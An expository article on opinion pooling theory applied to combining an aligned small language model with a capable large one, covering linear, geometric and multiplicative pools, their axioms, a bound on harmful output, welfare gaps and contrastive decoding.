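# What opinion pooling theory says about combining an aligned small language model with a capable large one

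## Logits, probabilities and the rules for pooling them

Opinion pooling merges several probability distributions over the same outcomes into one. Statisticians and philosophers have studied it since the 1960s, mostly for panels of human experts, such as forecasters who give different chances of a flood to an official who needs a single figure. A language model produces a probability distribution over the next token, so two models running on the same text produce two distributions over the same outcomes. Programmers merge these with formulas already found in the pooling literature, which also contains theorems about what each formula preserves.

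One use of such merging is to combine a small model, S, with a large one, L. Developers have trained S to behave as they wish, for example to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. L has more knowledge and skill but has had less of that training, or none. The hope is that the combined probabilities will show L's capability and S's behaviour without further training of L. Retraining L is often not an option. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, observe that practitioners increasingly rely on models whose parameters they cannot easily update.

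### From logits to probabilities

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes one real number for every token in the vocabulary, and this number is the token's logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z(x) into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit, which makes it positive, and divides by the total, which makes the results sum to one:

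p(x) = exp(z(x)) / Σ exp(z(y)), with the sum running over all tokens y.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example with six words, whose logits are 0, −0.03, 0.21, 1.13, 1.305 and 0.525. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.086, 0.083, 0.106, 0.265, 0.316 and 0.145, so the fifth word, "fox", is the most probable continuation. The program running the model then draws a token from the distribution or takes the most probable one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

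Only the differences between logits matter. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, and the division removes that factor. A logit is therefore the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens. Now let u(x) be S's logit for token x and v(x) be L's, and add the two with weights a and b:

exp(a·u(x) + b·v(x)) = exp(u(x))^a · exp(v(x))^b ∝ S(x)^a · L(x)^b.

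The sign ∝ means "equal up to a factor that does not depend on x", and the softmax division cancels that factor. Adding weighted logits is therefore the same as multiplying powers of the two models' probabilities and renormalising. The algebra holds for any real weights a and b, including negative weights and weights that do not sum to one. This general form is a signed log-linear combination.

Pooling only makes sense if both models assign probabilities to the same tokens. Models from different families usually have different vocabularies, so Chan and colleagues convert each model's output into probabilities over bytes, the units in which computers store text.

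### Three pooling rules

The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities:

P(x) = w·S(x) + (1 − w)·L(x), with w between 0 and 1.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace linear pooling, which averages probability distributions, to a 1961 paper by Stone, or even to Laplace. It is also the usual way of combining language models. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) describes the conventional ensemble as a weighted or unweighted average of the models' next-token distributions.

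The geometric pool, also known as the logarithmic pool, takes a weighted geometric mean instead and rescales it:

P(x) = c·S(x)^w · L(x)^(1−w), again with w between 0 and 1.

The constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. Averaging the two models' logits gives this rule, by the algebra above. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers this perhaps the most natural way to view the rule, since log-odds measure the strength of evidence.

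The multiplicative pool multiplies the probabilities without taking a mean, and includes a fixed extra distribution P₀, the calibrating distribution:

P(x) = c·P₀(x)·S(x)·L(x).

When P₀ is uniform, it drops out and leaves the plain product, which corresponds to adding the logits with a weight of one each. All three rules extend to any number of members. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) defines a generalised multiplicative pool in which each member's exponent can be any real number, including a negative one. The exponent on the pool's calibrating distribution is one minus the sum of the members' exponents, so that distribution drops out when they sum to one.

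Suppose the models assign three possible tokens the probabilities S = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and L = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). With equal weights, the linear pool is (0.40, 0.25, 0.35). The other two rules use the product of the two models' probabilities for each token, which is 0.07, 0.06 and 0.06. Dividing these products by their total, 0.19, gives the plain product, about (0.37, 0.32, 0.32). Taking their square roots before dividing by the new total gives the geometric pool, about (0.35, 0.32, 0.32).

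The linear pool puts the second token last, because neither model favours it. Under the other two rules the second and third tokens tie, since 0.2 × 0.3 equals 0.1 × 0.6. Moderate support from both models therefore counts as much as strong support from one and weak support from the other. The plain product and the equal-weight geometric pool always rank tokens in the same order, but the product is more peaked, because it is the square of the geometric pool before rescaling. Halving the sampling temperature, the number by which a program divides the logits before applying softmax, would turn the geometric pool into the product.

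*Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) compares a linear pool to picking one of the models at random and sampling from it, and a product to sampling from all of them at once and counting only the draws on which they agree. A token from the linear pool may therefore be likely under one model and very unlikely under the other, and the second model must then continue from text unlike what it would normally generate.

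The pooling rules differ most in how much a low probability affects the result. Neyman imagines a monster under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and reports 0.04% for it and 49.98% for each of the others. A second expert does the same with the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third, but a linear pool cannot go above 49.98% for it, while an equal-weight geometric (or logarithmic) pool gives about 94.6%. For the extreme case where a member gives an outcome zero probability, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) contrasts the logarithmic pool, in which any member with non-zero weight can veto the outcome, with the linear pool, in which no member can. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, note that writers on pooling have usually regarded the veto as a serious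 defect. For someone who wants S to keep L away from certain outputs, it seems more like a reason to use the logarithmic pool. However, softmax never yields an exact zero from finite logits, so a language model can make an output very unlikely in the pool but cannot rule it out completely.

Chan and colleagues derive the same contrast from an optimisation problem. They look for the distribution with the smallest weighted average Kullback–Leibler divergence between it and the members, a measure that depends on the order of the two distributions. One order gives the linear pool and penalises assigning low probability to outcomes that are likely under some member. The other gives the geometric pool and penalises assigning high probability to outcomes that are unlikely under some member. In their text-generation experiments, rules of the second kind, such as the product, consistently did better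 than averaging probabilities. Those experiments combined different prompts and different general-purpose models, so they give some reason to prefer multiplying to averaging but no direct evidence about pairing an aligned small model with a capable large one.

### The axioms and what they force

Two distributions can be combined in infinitely many ways. Researchers usually choose among them axiomatically, by stating properties that a good rule should have and then proving which rules have them. The table covers the five properties that matter most for combining language models. An "event" in the table is any set of outcomes, such as all the tokens that could open a refusal. The answers leave aside "dictatorships", in which one member has all the weight.

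| Axiom | Requirement | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity preservation | If all members hold the same distribution, the pool returns it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eventwise independence | The pooled probability of an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event | Yes | No | No |
| Marginalisation | Pooling and then ignoring some distinctions between outcomes gives the same result as ignoring them first and then pooling | Yes | No | No |
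| External Bayesianity | Updating every member on the same evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling and then updating | No | Yes | No |
| Individualwise Bayesianity | It makes no difference whether one member receives a piece of evidence before pooling or the group receives it afterwards | No | No | Yes |

Dietrich and List give three results that connect these axioms to the three rules. The first, which they credit to Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981), is that when there are more than two outcomes, only linear pools satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. This doesn't hold with just two outcomes, because a member's probability for one then determines its probability for the other, so even a geometric pool's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event.

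This theorem rules out trusting L on some tokens and S on others within a single distribution. Dietrich and List point out that weights that vary from event to event can break the additivity of probabilities. In the running example, taking S's probability for the first token and L's for the other two gives a total of 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.6. Rescaling would fix the total, but each token's probability would then depend on what the models assign to all the other tokens, which violates eventwise independence.

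McConway also proved that eventwise independence and marginalisation are equivalent. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* (2024) gives an example in which geometric pooling fails both. Rodrigo gives heavy rain, light rain and no rain probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and Stefan gives them 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. If they merge the two kinds of rain before pooling, they agree, and the geometric pool for "no rain" is 0.5. If they pool over all three outcomes, it rises to about 0.51, although both forecasters said 0.5. Their disagreement about the kind of rain lowers the geometric mean for each kind, and rescaling moves some of the lost probability to "no rain". The effect is tiny with three outcomes, but it matters more when the outcomes are whole texts.

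The second result is that geometric pools are externally Bayesian and preserve unanimity. The converse is false, because other rules also have both properties, including some whose weights change with the distributions being pooled. Extra axioms can single out geometric pooling, but Dietrich and List regard them as technical and not compelling in their own right. One such axiom, which Koliander and colleagues call the likelihood principle, requires the pooled value at a point to depend only on the members' values at that point, apart from rescaling. Only geometric pools satisfy both this axiom and external Bayesianity, at least for the continuous distributions they study.

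The third result, Dietrich and List's own, is that the multiplicative pools are the only individualwise Bayesian rules, provided every member gives every outcome a positive probability. They start with a group whose members all hold the uniform distribution, and call the rule's result for that group P₀. They then replace the uniform distributions with the members' real ones, one at a time. Each replacement counts as an update, because any distribution can arise from the uniform one given suitable evidence. By the axiom, it therefore multiplies the group's result by that member's distribution, so the final result is P₀ times the product of all the members' distributions.

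The plain product violates unanimity because it treats agreement as extra support. If S and L both held (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), their normalized product would be about (0.91, 0.07, 0.02). Elkin and Pettigrew show that a weighted product of the members' probabilities preserves unanimity only if the weights sum to one.

A rule with the first two properties in the table, unanimity preservation and eventwise independence, must be linear. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a 1964 theorem by Madansky showing that the only externally Bayesian linear pools are dictatorships. A rule can therefore have all three properties only if it replaces one model's distribution with the other's.

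### External Bayesianity and the sum of the weights

A likelihood function f(x) represents a piece of evidence: it gives the probability of seeing that evidence if x is the true outcome. To update a distribution on the evidence, multiply each probability by f(x) and rescale. Now combine S and L with exponents a and b, ignoring constant factors:

Pool, then update: S(x)^a · L(x)^b · f(x).

Update, then pool: (S(x)·f(x))^a · (L(x)·f(x))^b = S(x)^a · L(x)^b · f(x)^(a+b).

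The two lines agree when a + b = 1, which completes the proof. Dietrich and List give this argument for geometric pools, which have non-negative weights, but no step depends on the sign of a weight. Weights of 1.5 and −0.5 therefore satisfy external Bayesianity, just as two weights of one half do. The converse also holds. If the weights sum to anything else, f(x) and f(x)^(a+b) will differ by more than a constant factor for some evidence, and the order of pooling and updating will matter. So a signed log-linear combination with fixed weights is externally Bayesian exactly when its weights sum to one.

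In the running example, suppose the evidence has probability 1 if the true outcome is either of the first two tokens and 0.5 if it is the third, so that f = (1, 1, 0.5).

| Rule | Pool, then update | Update both models, then pool | Update S only, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | (0.48, 0.30, 0.21) | (0.44, 0.32, 0.24) | (0.42, 0.26, 0.33) |
| Geometric, equal weights | (0.42, 0.39, 0.19) | (0.42, 0.39, 0.19) | (0.39, 0.36, 0.25) |
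| Plain product | (0.44, 0.38, 0.19) | (0.48, 0.41, 0.10) | (0.44, 0.38, 0.19) |

For the geometric pool, the first two columns match, as external Bayesianity requires. For the product, the first and third columns match, as individualwise Bayesianity requires, while updating both models counts the same evidence twice and lowers the third token's probability to 0.10. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) also states that its two-input product rule fails external Bayesianity. It distinguishes the two axioms by what gets updated, which is every input by a common likelihood for external Bayesianity and one input by its own likelihood for individualwise Bayesianity.

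Elkin and Pettigrew use a weaker version of external Bayesianity, stated only for evidence that rules outcomes out completely, so f takes only the values 0 and 1. Raising 0 or 1 to a positive power doesn't change it, so they can say that all multiplicative rules have the property, whatever their weights sum to. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) describes the same invariance for log-linear pooling, where eliminating some hypotheses leaves the ratios among the rest unchanged. In a language model, this means a programmer can remove forbidden tokens before or after adding the logits and get the same result. When evidence makes some tokens less likely without excluding them, the order is irrelevant only if the weights sum to one.

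Dietrich and List defend external Bayesianity as a safeguard against manipulation, because if the order of pooling and updating mattered, anyone who controlled when information came out could steer the group's opinion. Elkin and Pettigrew are less sure that it is worth having. In their example, Daniel thinks it very likely that a certain horse won yesterday's race, Fang thinks it very unlikely, and both then learn that the horse won. It seems reasonable to give Daniel more weight from then on, since his judgement now has the better record, but the axiom assumes that the weights stay fixed. Elkin and Pettigrew also include a theorem by Raiffa, which shows that a linear pool becomes consistent with updating if each member's weight changes in proportion to the probability that the member gave to the evidence. A failure of external Bayesianity may therefore mean only that the weights should have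 changed. In the table's example, S gave the evidence a probability of 0.95 and L gave it 0.70, so changing the weights from one half each to about 0.58 and 0.42 brings the linear pool's first two columns back into agreement.

### Shared and private information

Which axioms are reasonable depends on where the members' opinions came from. Dietrich and List separate two pure cases. In the first, all members have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. In the second, each member has private information in addition to a fixed background that they all share.

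Geometric pooling suits a group whose members all have the same information. If they all reach the same conclusion, the group has no reason to reach a different one. New evidence also reaches them all at once, which is the situation that external Bayesianity describes.

Both axioms lose their appeal when experts have private information. Dietrich and List suppose that every expert on a climate panel assigns 0.9 to an event, each having raised a much lower prior probability because of separate evidence. The group has more evidence than any one member, so its probability should be above 0.9. Multiplying two such experts' probabilities for each outcome and normalizing gives 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. Multiplicative pooling suits this case, with a calibrating distribution that prevents the shared background from being counted once per member. For two members with the same prior, this distribution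 is proportional to one over that prior, a formula that reappears in proxy tuning.

Neyman illustrates the two cases with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. Two experts estimate the chance of heads on tomorrow's flip. Each has seen one flip come up heads, which raises their estimates from 1/2 to 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right joint estimate is 2/3, and linear and geometric pools both return it. If they saw different flips, the right estimate is 3/4, but both pools still return 2/3, which is too close to 1/2.

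In the second case the plain product overshoots, giving (2/3)² / ((2/3)² + (1/3)²), or 4/5. Multiplying is exact only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the outcome is known. The two flips are not, because both also carry information about the coin's bias, which affects tomorrow's flip. Dietrich and List note more generally that individualwise Bayesianity is no longer compelling if the members' private information is correlated. In practice, forecasters tend to fall between the pure cases. Neyman reports that Satopää and colleagues obtained good results on real forecasts with weights that summed to 2 however many forecasters there were. That sum is larger than a geometric pool's, which is 1, and for any sizeable panel it is far smaller than a full product's, which equals the number of forecasters.

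Baccelli and Stewart describe a case that does not fit this division. The members in their model share a prior and have private information, which calls for multiplication on Dietrich and List's account, yet a geometric pool can reproduce the answer of an ideal Bayesian. This works because each member learns only that certain states of the world are impossible, and the geometric pool's veto keeps every excluded state at probability zero. Linear pools with positive weights cannot do this except in trivial cases. The result depends on exact zeros, so it does not extend to softmax probabilities.

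Dietrich and List hold that linear pooling can be justified on procedural grounds, as a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but not on epistemic grounds, as a way to reach the best-supported conclusion. Linear pooling treats each question separately, so it is simple to carry out, and nobody can shift the group's opinion on one event by adding other events to the agenda or removing them. A developer is unlikely to care about fairness between S and L, but protection against a changed list of outcomes is more useful in practice, as the rain example suggests.

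An aligned small model, S, and a capable large one, L, fall between the two pure cases. Their training texts usually overlap a great deal, which is a reason for weights that sum to one. But S has also had training in behaviour that L lacks, and L has learned things from its data that S has not, which favours something closer to multiplication. Pooling theory also treats each distribution as an opinion about which outcome is true. When S gives a refusal a probability of 0.7, that figure reflects how its developers want it to act, and there may be no fact for it to be right or wrong about. The theorems still hold, because they concern only the numbers, but any argument for a rule that rests on evidence and truth needs to be re-examined before it is applied to conduct.

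## The geometric mean of an aligned model and a capable one

The simplest way to multiply the two models' probabilities is the geometric pool:

P(x) = S(x)^w · L(x)^(1−w) / Z, where Z = Σ S(y)^w · L(y)^(1−w).

Z is the normaliser, the sum of the products before rescaling. The pool equals L when w = 0 and S when w = 1.

Pairing a clean small model with a capable large one has some experimental support. In *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined large models trained on uncurated data with small benign ones. This reduced copyright infringement, privacy violations and the effects of data poisoning (harmful examples planted in the training text), while preserving the large models' performance. These are favourable cases, because the harm comes from particular texts that the small model has never seen. Differences in general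 conduct, such as when to refuse a request, are harder to separate from the models' other differences.

### The compromise between the two models

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution R to S is KL(R‖S) = Σ R(x) log(R(x)/S(x)). It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. To see why the geometric pool minimises the weighted average divergence to the two models, take any distribution R. Since the weights sum to one, the two sums combine:

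w·KL(R‖S) + (1−w)·KL(R‖L) = Σ R(x) log( R(x) / (S(x)^w · L(x)^(1−w)) ) = KL(R‖P) − log Z.

The last step uses the definition of the pool, S(x)^w · L(x)^(1−w) = Z·P(x). Only KL(R‖P) depends on R, and it is zero exactly when R = P. The geometric pool is therefore the unique minimiser, and the minimum is −log Z. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves the general version.

In the running example, with S = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), L = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and equal weights, Z is about 0.754 and the minimum average divergence is 0.282, using natural logarithms. The geometric pool's divergence is 0.297 to S and 0.266 to L. The linear pool's average divergence is slightly higher, at 0.295.

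These divergences mainly penalise output to which either model assigns low probability, so the combination loses much of what is distinctive to each model. This may include refusals from S that L would rarely give and specialised answers from L that S would rarely give.

Raising w brings the pool closer to S and takes it further from L, so no weight is best for both. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* also shows that if some weight puts the pool equally far from S and L, Z is smallest at that weight. In the example this happens at w ≈ 0.51. A small Z is a disadvantage for limiting harm.

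### Knowledge and values in one average

For any two tokens x and y, the normaliser cancels from the pool's odds:

log(P(x)/P(y)) = w·log(S(x)/S(y)) + (1−w)·log(L(x)/L(y)).

The same formula applies whether x and y differ in accuracy or in safety. Suppose one prompt asks for a date, and L gives odds of 99 to 1 for the right year over a wrong one, while S, which never learned the date, gives even odds. A second prompt makes a dangerous request, and S gives odds of 99 to 1 for declining over complying, while L gives even odds. With equal weights, the pool gives odds of about 10 to 1 in both cases, so it names the right year 91% of the time and declines 91% of the time. Raising w to 0.8 increases the chance of declining to 97.5% but reduces the chance of naming the right year to 71%. The ideal w is 0 for the date and 1 for the request, so any fixed weight makes the pool less reliable than the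 better model on at least one of the prompts.

The pool therefore reflects S's gaps in knowledge as well as its good behaviour. If S has no information about a question and spreads its probability evenly, its factor is the same for every answer, so the pool reduces to L(x)^(1−w), rescaled. This is the same as sampling L at temperature 1/(1−w), which is 2 with equal weights. Suppose a question has ten plausible answers, and L gives the right one 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. Pooling L with equal weight with an S that gives each answer 0.1 lowers the right answer to about 0.51. An even S doesn't change the ranking, so a program that always takes the most probable answer would still get it right. An S that is confidently wrong does more damage because it can change the ranking.

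Confident experts have an especially strong effect on a geometric pool. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives an example in which one expert assigns two outcomes 0.1% and 99.9% while another assigns 50% to each. The equal-weight geometric pool is about 3% and 97%, while the linear pool is about 25% and 75%. The geometric pool averages the experts' log-odds, which for the first outcome are about −6.9 and zero, so the result is still far from even.

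Neyman and Roughgarden consider this sensible if the experts are calibrated, meaning that outcomes they give a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. A probability of 0.1% from a calibrated expert is strong evidence, while 50% is none. Without calibration, the pool can fail badly. Suppose an expert with weight w gives probability e^(−T) to an outcome that then occurs, and the other expert gives it one half. The pool's probability is about e^(−wT), so its logarithmic loss (minus the log of the probability given to what happened) is about wT. This loss grows without limit as T rises, while the other expert's loss stays at log 2.

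A model may also assign a high probability for reasons unrelated to evidence. If S refuses with probability 0.999 because its developers rewarded refusals, and L refuses with probability 0.5, the pool refuses 97% of the time, which is what the developers wanted. But if S gives 0.999 to a wrong date and L gives 0.9 to the right one, the pool gives the wrong date about 91% of the time. Likewise, if L gives 0.999 to a harmful continuation, perhaps because the prompt opens a text it has memorised, and S gives 0.9 to a harmless one, the pool produces the harmful continuation about 91% of the time.

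Neyman and Roughgarden cite evidence that neural networks, including language models, are calibrated when trained on logarithmic loss. This evidence applies to L's pretraining, but it gives less reason to trust S's confidence if S's later training rewarded preferred responses instead of accurate prediction.

### A bound on harmful output

Let H be a set of harmful outputs, and let S(H), L(H) and P(H) be the total probabilities that the two models and the pool give to it. Hölder's inequality limits the sum of the products:

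Σ S(x)^w · L(x)^(1−w) ≤ S(H)^w · L(H)^(1−w), with the sum running over x in H.

The proof is short. A weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean, so (S(x)/S(H))^w · (L(x)/L(H))^(1−w) is at most w·S(x)/S(H) + (1−w)·L(x)/L(H). Over the whole of H, the right-hand side adds up to w + (1−w) = 1. Multiplying through by S(H)^w · L(H)^(1−w) gives the inequality, and dividing by the normaliser gives the bound:

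P(H) ≤ S(H)^w · L(H)^(1−w) / Z.

With S(H) = 0.001, L(H) = 0.2, w = 0.5 and Z = 0.5, the numerator is the square root of 0.0002, or about 0.014, so the geometric pool's probability of harm is at most about 0.028. The linear pool's is 0.1005, and it would still be 0.1, half of L's rate, if S never produced anything harmful. The geometric bound, by contrast, falls by a factor of about 3.2 each time S(H) falls tenfold. Here the bound is about a seventh of L's rate but 28 times S's, so it guarantees that the geometric pool is much safer than L, but not that it is as safe as S.

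The bound weakens as the models diverge, because Z shrinks. Z is 1 if S and L are identical and smaller otherwise, since −log Z is the smallest average divergence any distribution can have to the two models. With the harm rates above, the bound exceeds the linear pool's 0.1005 once Z falls below about 0.14. Once Z falls below about 0.07, the bound exceeds L's own harm rate of 0.2 and no longer guarantees an improvement on L.

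The pool can really become that harmful. Suppose there are three possible outputs: a refusal, a harmless answer and a harmful answer.

| | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.998999 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| L | 0.000001 | 0.799999 | 0.2 |
| Geometric pool, equal weights | 0.062 | 0.056 | 0.882 |

Each model gives the other's preferred harmless output a very low probability, so the harmful output gets most of the pooled probability. The pool settled on the monster being under the third bed in the same way. That was an advantage because each low probability reflected something an expert had seen, whereas the models' low probabilities may reflect only a difference in style. The geometric pool is therefore safe only if S gives harmful outputs a low probability and both models give substantial probability to some of the same harmless outputs.

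*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) uses the equal-weight pool where such overlap is likely. The method splits a dataset in two and trains one model on each half, so if a copyrighted work appears only once, one of the models has never seen it. The aim is to keep the pool close to that model. The paper proves that the pool's divergence from that model is at most −2·log(1 − h), where h is the squared Hellinger distance between the two models, a measure of how little they overlap. With equal weights, 1 − h equals Z. By the identity above, the two divergences average −log Z, and neither is negative, so neither can exceed −2·log Z.

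In the paper's example, each model reproduces a different memorised text half the time and otherwise samples from a shared distribution. Each model gives the other's text zero probability, so the pool never produces either text, and Z is 0.5. The pool's divergence to each model is one bit, below the guaranteed maximum of two.

An aligned small model and a capable large one are less alike than two models trained in the same way on halves of one dataset. They differ in knowledge, style and willingness to answer, and every such difference reduces Z. A limit on average divergence is also weaker than a limit on the probability of a particular event. To derive the second limit from the first, *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* must also assume that the log ratio between the pool and the safe model is rarely far from its average.

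### Whether both models can gain

A pool can be the best available compromise and still leave both members worse off than they would be alone. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo) studies when every member gains from pooling. The members in the paper are hypothetical "subagents" within a single network, but the theorems concern only their distributions, so they apply equally to S and L.

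They take a member's welfare from an output to be the log of the probability that the member gives it. The welfare gap compares a member's average welfare under the pool with its average welfare when it acts alone. For S it is

Δ_S = Σ P(x) log S(x) − Σ S(x) log S(x) = Ent(S) − Ent(P) − KL(P‖S).

Ent is Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. S gains if the pool's outputs are, on average, more probable under S than S's own outputs are. By the second expression, this requires the pool's entropy to be lower than S's by more than the pool's divergence to S.

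With only two outcomes, S and L cannot both gain. Let s, l and p be the probabilities that S, L and the pool give to refusing, when the only alternative is to comply. The gap for S simplifies to

Δ_S = (p − s)·log(s/(1−s)),

and the gap for L has the same form. The pool's p always lies between s and l. If both models lean towards refusing, the pool is more decided than the less certain model, which gains, and less decided than the other, which loses. With s = 0.9 and l = 0.6, an equal-weight pool refuses with probability 0.79, and the gaps are −0.25 for S and +0.08 for L. If the models lean in opposite directions, both lose. With s = 0.9 and l = 0.2, the pool refuses with probability 0.6, and the gaps are −0.66 and −0.55.

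Linear pooling cannot benefit every member, however many outcomes there are. The weighted sum of the gaps equals the members' average entropy, minus the pool's entropy, minus the average divergence. Averaging different distributions gives a pool with higher entropy than the members' average, so the sum is negative and at least one member must lose. Lee, Kondor and Ngo liken the linear pool to a random dictatorship, in which each member sometimes has to accept an outcome chosen entirely by another. A geometric pool can benefit every member because it can be more concentrated than its members.

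With three or more outcomes, a geometric pool can benefit every member. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove this with a construction in which the members share a main answer and each has a different minor habit. For example, S's habit might be an unnecessary warning, and L's might be a rude aside. With two members, each gives its own habit a small probability ε, the other's habit ε³, and the shared answer the remaining probability. The table uses ε = 0.1 and equal weights.

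| | Shared answer | S's habit | L's habit | Welfare gap, each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | |
| L | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | |
| Geometric pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | +0.129 |
| Linear pool | 0.899 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 | −0.228 |

The square root of 0.1 × 0.001 is 0.01, so each habit has a weight of 0.01 before rescaling, and Z is 0.899 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.919. Dividing by Z gives the third row. S assigns an average log probability of −0.333 to its own outputs and −0.204 to the pool's. The gap is the difference between the two. By symmetry, L gains the same amount.

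The gain depends on the weights. If S has a weight of 0.8, S still gains 0.115 but L loses 0.067. The theorem holds for any weights below 1, but it may require a smaller ε. With the same weights and ε = 0.01, both models gain again.

S can gain from pooling even when something it avoids becomes more likely. The rude aside has a probability of 0.001 under S and 0.011 in the pool, so it is about eleven times as likely, but S gains overall because the shared answer has become more common. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that when a member is split into two parts whose geometric pool is the original member, a part can lose even when the whole gains. If S could be split into a part that carries its knowledge and a part that carries its restraint, a gain for S would not show that the restraint part had gained.

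For some sets of members, no weights work. Lee, Kondor and Ngo use members that each put almost all their probability on a different outcome, and show that the weighted sum of the gaps becomes negative as the members grow more certain. A simpler argument applies to S and L. Suppose S gives 0.9 to refusing and 0.05 to each of two other responses, while L gives 0.9 to complying and 0.05 to each of the others. S's average log probability depends only on how often the pool refuses, so S gains only if the pool refuses more than 90% of the time. Likewise, L gains only if the pool complies more than 90% of the time, and no pool can do both, whatever its weights or pooling rule.

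Lee, Kondor and Ngo show that members also cannot, in general, all gain if they are only slight variations on the pool, because their gains and losses then cancel to a first approximation. For all of them to gain, the members must share a main answer and differ markedly on the rest. The running example doesn't meet this condition, and its equal-weight pool has gaps of −0.59 for S and −0.47 for L.

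When S firmly refuses a dangerous request and L firmly complies, a developer wants the combined model to refuse, which is a loss for L. Unanimous gain is therefore a poor test of whether a combination is safe. It is more useful for finding prompts on which S and L conflict little.

### Whether probabilities are preferences

To use the word "welfare" is to assume that a model prefers the outputs to which it gives high probability. Lee, Kondor and Ngo borrow this idea from active inference, a theory in which an agent predicts the outcomes it aims to bring about. In one of their examples, a hungry agent gives high probability to finding food.

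A base model such as L may not fit that description. It gives some probability to spelling mistakes because people make them, just as a weather forecaster gives some probability to rain without wanting any. If L is calibrated, its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in text like its training data, so we don't need preferences to explain them. On this reading, L's 0.2 for a harmful answer only estimates how often such an answer occurs, and nothing of value is lost if the pool gives it a different probability.

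Log probability is also an odd measure of preference. Suppose S has ten equally likely wordings of a refusal, each with probability 0.09, and one compliant answer with probability 0.1. S refuses nine times out of ten, yet the compliant answer has the highest welfare of any single output. Sampling S at a lower temperature would also raise its expected welfare, even without a partner, and always choosing its most probable output would raise it the most.

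*Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (2022) argues that the likelihood a model gives an output often doesn't match the output's usefulness for a task, and that this mismatch is key to explaining why some methods of choosing outputs work better than others. This is a reason not to treat a high probability under S as proof that an output is good. It doesn't settle what the model itself prefers, because usefulness here means value for the task.

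Lee, Kondor and Ngo reply that developers train language models to maximise the log probability of the training text, so if a network has an implicit utility function, log probability is the natural candidate. A weighted sum is also the standard way to combine utilities in welfare economics, and converting the weighted sum of log probabilities back into a distribution gives the geometric pool.

The objective supports only part of that conclusion. Pretraining adjusts the model's probabilities to fit fixed text, whereas the welfare gap holds the probabilities fixed and varies the text. Learning to predict text well does not by itself teach a network to favour text that is easy to predict. Lee, Kondor and Ngo present the framework as a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have found such subagents inside any particular network. The theorems still hold without the premise if "welfare" means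 only how typical an output is of a given model.

The premise is more plausible for S, because its developers trained it to give higher probability to responses they preferred. But S's probabilities also reflect everything the model learned from ordinary text, including its gaps and errors. To see the effect of the later training, one has to compare S's probabilities with those of its base model, which a geometric pool of S and L doesn't include.

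## Contrastive decoding: subtracting a weaker model

Contrastive decoding generates text by subtracting a small model's log-probability for each token from a large model's, which is equivalent to dividing the large model's probability by the small one's. Li, Holtzman and colleagues introduced it in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) to improve a large model's writing, not its alignment. Small models repeat themselves and wander off topic more than large ones do, so the method uses the small model, the amateur A, to show what the large model, the expert E, should avoid. The small model's role is therefore the opposite of S's role in a geometric pool. Proxy tuning and emulated fine-tuning, which do aim at good behaviour, also subtract a model, and contrastive decoding is the simplest case for studying the effect of that subtraction.

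### The original method

At each step, the program finds the expert's most probable token and discards every token whose expert probability is less than a set fraction of that token's. Li and colleagues set the fraction to one tenth. Each remaining token gets the score

score(x) = log E(x) − log A(x).

The program then searches for the continuation with the highest total score, keeping the five best partial texts at each step. In one example, the text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii, and the expert gives high probability to repeating those names. The expert gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but "1961" scores highest because its probability is much higher under the expert than under the amateur.

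The experiments paired GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) with GPT-2 small (100 million), and OPT models of 6.7 and 13 billion parameters with one of 125 million. Each expert continued the first 32 words of news stories, Wikipedia articles and fiction. On average, human raters preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws from the most probable tokens, 2.6 times as often as the reverse for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency. For the fluency of fiction by GPT-2 XL, however, raters favoured nucleus sampling in 49% of judgements and contrastive decoding in 40%. Results improved as the size gap between expert and amateur grew.

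### Weights that sum to zero

The score ranks the tokens that survive the cutoff by E(x)/A(x), a log-linear combination with weights 1 and −1. If both models receive the same evidence, the likelihood f(x) multiplies both E(x) and A(x) and cancels. Shared evidence can therefore affect the ranking only by changing which tokens survive the cutoff.

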